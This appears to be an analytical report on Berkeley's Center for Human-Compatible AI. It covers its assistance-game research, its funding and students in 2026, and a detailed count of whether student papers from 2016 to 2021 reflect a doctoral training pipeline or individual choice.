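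Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and in the other four, whose order varied, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The expert was Micah Carroll, who had run the *Overcooked* study six years earlier. The participants did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and Carroll 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone, though the size of the reduction is uncertain because there were so few participants. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

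The study shows that assistance games can be computed, at least for a task like this one, despite the old complaint that they were too hard. It does not resolve Carey's objection about robots with wrong assumptions, because the practice and test houses came from the same collection, which gave the assistant a good idea of what people might want to build. A designer of a general assistant has no such collection of human goals. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a chatbot version in which one language model would play the user and another would judge whether the user's task was done, but left it for future work.

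Few people at CHAI now seem to work on assistance games. Only three of its 20 listed doctoral students, including Laidlaw, mention them in their profiles. Graduates have also taken the idea elsewhere. The Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, for example, lists a 2025 paper called *Open-Universe Assistance Games*.

### CHAI in 2026

CHAI probably has slightly fewer doctoral students than in 2021, when it had 22 to 24. Its directory lists 20, but seven of them started in 2019 or 2020, so by September 2026 they had reached or passed the usual length of a Berkeley doctorate, and some may have left. The other 13 started between 2021 and 2025, an average of fewer than three a year.

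The number of possible advisers grew slightly. CHAI lists ten faculty members, and five of them are computer scientists at Berkeley, up from three at the launch. The two newcomers are Emma Pierson, who works on inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who works on public health and human behavior. Their arrival broadens the center's research more than it adds advisers for work on its original problem.

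The 2021 renewal ran for five years, until around January 2026, and it is unclear what replaced it. CHAI may not have needed a replacement right away. At the end of 2021 it held about $11 million in cash and pledges. Its highest recorded spending up to then was $2 million a year, and at that rate the money would last until the middle of 2027. Some students also have their own funding. Laidlaw had a defense fellowship and one from Open Philanthropy, and Karim Abdel Sadek, who started in 2025, has a fellowship in cooperative AI.

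CHAI received government money late and in small amounts. It held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, when the National Science Foundation paid for 51 people to draw up a research agenda for provably safe AI.

Russell's most visible activity since the renewal has been arguing for regulation. In the year to May 2023 he gave hundreds of talks and interviews and publicly called for a pause in giant AI experiments. He also attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street, spoke with the staff of several US senators and advised negotiators on the European Union's AI Act. The year was unusual because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and politicians suddenly wanted advice. Russell remains CHAI's main supervisor, and 11 of the 20 doctoral students name him as an adviser.

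### Doctorates, fellowships and company jobs

When Shah changed fields in 2017, he saw CHAI as the one place to do a doctorate on safety. Newcomers now have many more choices, most of them faster than a doctorate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which describes the field in 2025, reports that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. By then, MATS was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Part of the rise may come from people applying to several programs at once. Over the same period, CHAI has added students slowly and at a fairly steady rate.

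Companies have the advantage in both pay and equipment. The average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of the specialized chips called GPUs, and Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Laidlaw's team avoided the problem by choosing a task that didn't need such a model, and wrote a simulator that ran about a hundred times as fast as Minecraft.

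Time may matter even more to people who expect human-level AI within a few years. A student who starts a six-year doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2032. By January 2023, Chan was working at METR while still enrolled at Berkeley.

Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access to the best models than academics, though many researchers think they need a company job to study those models. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Doctoral students have much more freedom to choose a question and publish the answer.

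Nonprofits avoid the commercial pressure but depend on a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, more than 17 times CHAI's entire 2021 renewal. Transformer, which is also funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, argues that weak ideas can escape criticism that outsiders would have made, because many of the researchers and donors live near each other and know each other socially. A university department puts safety researchers in daily contact with people who don't share their assumptions.

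The short programs also draw on people with university training. Filan manages research at MATS, and Owain Evans, a CHAI affiliate with a doctorate from MIT, mentors its fellows.

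## Training pipeline or individual choice: explaining the output of 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, CHAI's sixteen early students led 22 of the papers the center listed as its own, up from 13 in the previous three years. More than half of the later papers relied mainly on experiments with trained neural networks, compared with one of the earlier 13. The timing of the papers, the increase in their number, and the change in their methods may have different explanations.

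### What each explanation predicts

The pipeline effect is the part of the output due to funded training places. Individual choice is the main alternative explanation, but there are others. Students may have learned their methods from advisers and from the deep learning researchers around them in BAIR. Hired engineers may have made experiments practical. The whole field may also have been moving towards neural networks, and CHAI with it.

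| Explanation | When papers appear | How many | What kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Mostly two to four years after students enter | Grows with the number of students | Changes only if new students bring new methods |
| Individual choice | Soon after a person takes up the subject | A few people lead most of them | Differs between students who entered together |
| Advisers and BAIR | At any time | Limited by advisers' time | Depends on the co-authors |
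| Hired engineers | From 2019 | More experiments per student | Experiments, with engineers among the authors |
| Field-wide move | No prediction | No prediction | The same change at other organizations, at about the same time or earlier |

A research group's methods can change because it recruits people who use different methods (composition change) or because its existing members adopt new ones (within-person change). A training pipeline could explain composition change. Either can produce the same shift in the group's papers, so telling them apart requires knowing who wrote each paper and when that person joined.

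### Counting the papers

Russell's 2020 progress report lists CHAI's publications up to the middle of that year, and his 2022 report continues the list to the end of 2021. Both include much faculty work on other subjects, such as Halpern's on causality. This section counts only papers whose first author was one of the sixteen early students, because in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work.

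It leaves out theses, books and white papers, and two papers that grew out of research Sam Toyer and Rachel Freedman did before they came to Berkeley. It also leaves out five papers on other subjects: two by Smitha Milli on human psychology, two by Jaime Fisac on control theory, and one by Thanard Kurutach on planning from images.

Each paper is dated by its first appearance, because the printed years can be misleading. For example, CHAI's list dates Dylan Hadfield-Menell's paper on incomplete contracts to 2020, but it went online in April 2018.

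| Year | Proof or argument | Simulation | Human data | Trained network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2017 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each paper appears in the column for its main type of support, though the choice is sometimes close. *Should Robots be Obedient?* has both theorems and simulations, and counts as proof. Adam Gleave's paper on comparing reward functions also has theorems, but counts under trained networks because its experiments gave better evidence that the measure was useful. Rohin Shah's study of human biases trained a network on simulated demonstrators, so it could count as a simulation. Dan Hendrycks's paper on shared human values tested language models against human judgements, so it could count as human data. Milli's 2018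 paper on reconstructing a model from its explanations counts as proof, but also has experiments on networks.

If the last four of these were all classified the other way, trained networks would account for 2 of the 13 early papers and 9 of the 22 later ones, instead of 1 and 12. Restoring the five papers on other subjects would instead bring the counts to 2 of 16 and 13 of 24. The share of papers on networks still rises with either change.

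The table does exaggerate the decline of theory, because newer students outside the sixteen were still producing it. In 2021 Scott Emmons wrote with Critch and Russell about symmetry in games where all players share a payoff. Paria Rashidinejad and her co-authors analyzed how well a machine can learn from a fixed set of recorded behavior, and Cassidy Laidlaw and Russell studied when people's decisions reveal their preferences. All three papers are mainly mathematical.

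The sixteen also account for a small part of CHAI's total output. In a report, Russell counted 54 papers by CHAI researchers in the 18 months from mid-2020, and only 13 on its list meet the rule used here.

### When the papers came, and how many

The pipeline effect looks strongest when the papers are grouped by their first author's admission date. Students who started in autumn 2016 count as admitted before the launch because they applied the previous winter.

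| Year | Admitted before the launch | Admitted after it | Entry date unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The older students led two to four papers a year throughout. The newer students' total rose steadily until 2020, as their number grew from two at the beginning of 2018 to four at the beginning of 2019 and about six at the beginning of 2020. Each therefore led roughly one paper a year, which is what a training pipeline should produce.

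But the rise depends on Hendrycks, who led one paper in 2019 and three in 2020. The other newer students led three papers a year from 2018 to 2020, although there were more of these students each year.

Hendrycks's work is also the hardest to credit to CHAI. His regular co-authors were Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Critch co-wrote one of the four papers, but none of CHAI's founding faculty co-wrote any. CHAI lists Hendrycks as a member, and he may have gained a lot from its seminars. But because he had other senior collaborators, he could probably have written those papers at Berkeley even if the center had never opened.

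The fall in 2021 is mostly due to how the papers are dated. Five of the 2020 papers and one from 2019 appeared at conferences in 2021, so counting by publication date would bring that year's total to nine. CHAI's list also stops in December 2021, so it probably misses papers that went online that year but were published in 2022. The lists can show growth up to 2020 but not whether it continued.

The newer students also tended to publish early. A Berkeley student would most likely publish a first paper in the second or third year, as Toyer did in November 2020 with a paper on testing whether machines that imitate people cope with changed conditions. Gleave and Hendrycks each led a paper within their first year, Micah Carroll led one within months of finishing his undergraduate degree, and Milli had led one before she started her doctorate.

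Training time therefore explains little about when the newer students began to publish. Several arrived with relevant experience or joined projects with people who had it. If CHAI's funding brought them to Berkeley, it affected output sooner than a simple model of doctoral training would predict.

### Why more of the work used neural networks

The older students changed how they worked, which we would not expect if new students had brought the new methods with them. The next table leaves out the two papers by Lawrence Chan and Freedman, whose entry dates are unclear.

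| First author admitted | Trained-network papers, 2016–18 | Trained-network papers, 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 0 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| After the launch | 1 of 5 | 7 of 11 |
| Both groups | 1 of 13 (8%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The newer students' share of all papers rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Suppose each group had kept its early habits, with none of the older students' papers and a fifth of the newer students' using trained networks. The share for 2019 to 2021 would then have been

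$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.55 \times 0.20 = 0.11.$$

The changing balance between the two groups therefore explains 3 percentage points of the total rise from 8 to 60 per cent. The rest came from changes within the groups.

Within a group, though, different people may lead the papers at different times. Hadfield-Menell and Fisac led all eight early papers by students admitted before the launch. Shah, Daniel Filan, Michael Dennis, Vael Gates and Thomas Krendl Gilbert led the nine later ones. Most of those five had already been at Berkeley for years without leading a paper that meets the rule.

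Only Milli and Gleave led papers in both periods. Milli first led three papers based on proofs and one based on networks, then three based on human data. Gleave first led a simulation paper, then two network papers. Two people are far too few to estimate what percentage of the change came from the training pipeline and what percentage from individual choice, and they moved in different directions.

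Papers on which the students were not first author add a little evidence that individual students changed their approach. Filan co-wrote a theoretical paper in 2016 and was studying the internal structure of neural networks by 2020. Hadfield-Menell's own early papers were mostly theory and simulation, but he co-wrote a 2019 paper on training networks to resist deliberately altered inputs. Dennis had come from theoretical computer science. At least some students clearly changed their methods, but the record does not show how much of the total shift they account for.

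A paper's co-authors predict its method better than its first author's entry date does. Anca Dragan co-wrote eight of the 22 later papers. Only one of those eight relied mainly on a trained network, compared with 11 of the other 14. The share hardly differed between the two entry groups, at 5 of 9 papers and 7 of 11. Dragan's field tests models of people, and three of her eight papers used human data.

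This may overstate her influence, because a student who wants to run experiments on people will look for an adviser who knows how. Supervisors also didn't always steer students towards their own methods. Russell co-wrote six of the 12 network papers and Critch five, while both continued to work on theory.

CHAI's choice of where to publish may also have encouraged experiments. Russell reported that the center aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences because it wanted its approach to become normal in AI rather than stay within a small safety community. He also thought the wider field was unlikely to adopt it without convincing evidence that it worked in practice. Students therefore had good reason to run experiments if they wanted to satisfy reviewers at machine learning conferences or persuade readers.

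Authorship also gives some indication of how much the hired engineers contributed. Russell names Cody Wild and Steven Wang as research engineers. Wild co-wrote three of the 12 network papers: the first on adversarial policies and both of Filan's on groups inside networks. The earliest came out in May 2019, four months after BERI received its grant for engineers. Wang co-wrote none of the 12. Engineers often help without becoming authors, so they probably contributed more than this suggests, but students evidently led most of the network papers without an engineer as a full partner.

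Safety teams at AI companies had moved to deep reinforcement learning before CHAI's students did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people which of two short clips showed better behavior. They trained a network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for a second network that learned to act. The same year, in *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and colleagues trained a network to block disastrous moves in Atari games and concluded that the method would not scale to harder problems.

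CHAI's students learned directly from the companies. Milli's one early paper on neural networks, from November 2017, trained one network to teach another with examples that people could also understand. She wrote it with Abbeel and Igor Mordatch of OpenAI, where she had interned that summer. Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences and, later, Gleave's paper on comparing reward functions.

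A field-wide move to neural networks explains why they became attractive to students from both entry groups at about the same time, but not why Gates used experiments with people while Dennis trained agents in mazes, when both had started in 2016. Not everyone in AI safety made the move, as MIRI, which had few ties to deep learning laboratories, was still publishing mostly mathematics in 2020.

### How outsiders judged the work

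Counting papers gives a workshop paper the same weight as an influential theorem. A pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety organizations for donors each December provides one check on quality.

In 2017 the reviewer found *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?* thoughtful and well analyzed, but was not convinced that a machine built on their ideas would accept correction as reliably as safety requires. The reviewer thought the team was promising but did not donate because CHAI was not looking for money.

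By 2020, the reviewer thought CHAI produced far more research than the other organizations, too much for the review to cover fully. CHAI also seemed better than many of them at working with the rest of academia, particularly on cutting-edge research unrelated to safety. Much of its work did not address human extinction, which was a drawback for donors worried about that risk.

Citations show a similar pattern. By Riedel and Deibel's count, CHAI ranked second among organizations for citations of technical safety research from 2016 to 2020, and MIRI ranked third. MIRI spent about $13.6 million in 2019 and 2020 combined, while CHAI spent $3.65 million.

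That comparison makes CHAI look better than it should, for two reasons. MIRI keeps much of its research private, so nobody can cite it. CHAI's spending also excludes much of the cost of its researchers, since professors draw university salaries and many students bring fellowships. Even so, the low figure is useful evidence about the pipeline, because a center that produced this much research for so little money was probably relying heavily on people whom others had already paid for.

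### What CHAI's members said about their own work

In a 2022 reply to the Astral Codex Ten essay on assistance games, Chan wrote that he thought it was a mistake to see CHAI as a single body pursuing Russell's program. He estimated that less than half of its people focused specifically on the safety of highly advanced AI. Of those, perhaps three-quarters worked on how machines can learn human values and a quarter on CIRL, the theory CHAI was best known for, which would be fewer than one in eight people at the center.

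The paper count is roughly consistent with this. Only two of the 22 later papers, Chan's *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* and Shah's *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, are mainly about assistance games. Russell uses the term more broadly and would add at least Shah's study of biases and Carroll's *Overcooked* experiment. Even four of 22 is a much smaller share than in the early period, when five of the 13 papers belonged to that program.

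Chan also reported that another student had informally surveyed CHAI's graduate students about the dispute over whether an uncertain machine would accept correction. Two-thirds sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell, and so did Chan. He doubted that anyone would find a good way to keep explicit probabilities over complicated reward functions before very advanced AI arrived. Like Carey, he also thought the theory left very little room for mistakes in the machine's starting assumptions.

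This is weak evidence about numbers. Chan was estimating from memory and speaking only for himself. He had not run the survey and gave neither its sample size nor its wording. He was also writing at least nine months after the end of 2021, by which time some of the early students had left and new ones had arrived. A student could also side with Yudkowsky on this question and still think Russell's approach worth pursuing.

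It is better evidence about how much freedom students had. Those who disagreed with the director about his central idea could say so in public, stay, and work on something else. Shah had given a similar account in 2020, saying that Russell talked most about assistance games but that other work also went on, especially on situations with several people or several machines. Chan credits Shah with calling CIRL "math poetry". Shah valued it as a way to state the problem precisely and regarded the algorithm in the original paper as an example.

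CHAI's papers spread across more subjects as the group grew. They should have stayed close to assistance games if CHAI's leaders had chosen the students' topics. A training pipeline can still explain the number of papers, but the students and the people they worked with must have chosen most of the subjects.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

The first evidence for individual choice is the timing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* went online in June 2016, two months before the launch, and Hadfield-Menell had committed himself to the problem a year earlier. CHAI's founding theory therefore did not depend on doctoral positions that CHAI created, and the existing working group may have helped persuade the funder to pay for a center.

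This applies less to the later papers, most of which had different first authors. But some of those people had also taken up the subject early. Filan had written about AI safety before CHAI existed, and Milli probably discovered it through Russell and Dragan's course in spring 2016. Together they led five of the 22 later papers. Gleave, who may have arrived with the same interest, led two more.

Students admitted before the launch led nine of the 22 papers, and CHAI did not create their places at Berkeley. Excluding these and Hendrycks's four papers leaves nine, or 41 per cent of the total, that new places might explain, including the two by students whose entry dates are unclear. This is an upper limit, because some of those students would have come to Berkeley anyway.

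Output was also very uneven. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Hendrycks led 16 of the 35 papers, while Kurutach and Olivia Watkins led none that count under the rule. Some imbalance is likely in any group of scientists, so this doesn't prove that the center was unimportant. But a different choice by one or two of the most prolific students would have changed the totals more than funding one more average student.

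The case for the center rests more on what it offered students once they were at Berkeley. Shah, Dennis and Filan already had places, but a place did not guarantee an adviser for a particular subject. Shah overstated the point when he later said CHAI was the only place to do a doctorate on safety. By 2017 the Australian National University, where Filan's former co-author Marcus Hutter worked, was producing enough safety papers for the donors' reviewer to remark on it. Still, moving to Canberra would have been a much bigger step for Shah than changing advisers at Berkeley.

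The authorship of the later papers supports this case. Seven of the 22 have at least one other member of the sixteen as a co-author. Students admitted after the launch, excluding Milli and Hendrycks, led four of the later papers, each with an older CHAI student as a co-author. Dennis worked on both of Gleave's, and Shah on Carroll's and Toyer's. This collaboration may explain how new students published so quickly and why the two entry groups used such similar methods.

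Those partnerships needed older students who cared about safety and new ones to join them. Without CHAI, Dennis and Gleave might both have worked on safety elsewhere, but they would have been much less likely to write three safety papers together, including their later work on Go. The new doctoral places probably increased output more by bringing such students together than by adding researchers.

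Commitment alone would not have given these students the support they had at Berkeley. Students elsewhere could get some help from a distance, and Russell reports that Hadfield-Menell advised and collaborated with graduate students at other universities who wanted to work on AI safety. It would be useful to compare the careers of CHAI's students with those of these students, and with those of applicants who told Berkeley they wanted to work with CHAI and narrowly missed admission. If the applicants who narrowly missed admission went on to publish as much safety research as the students who got in, admission itself made little difference.
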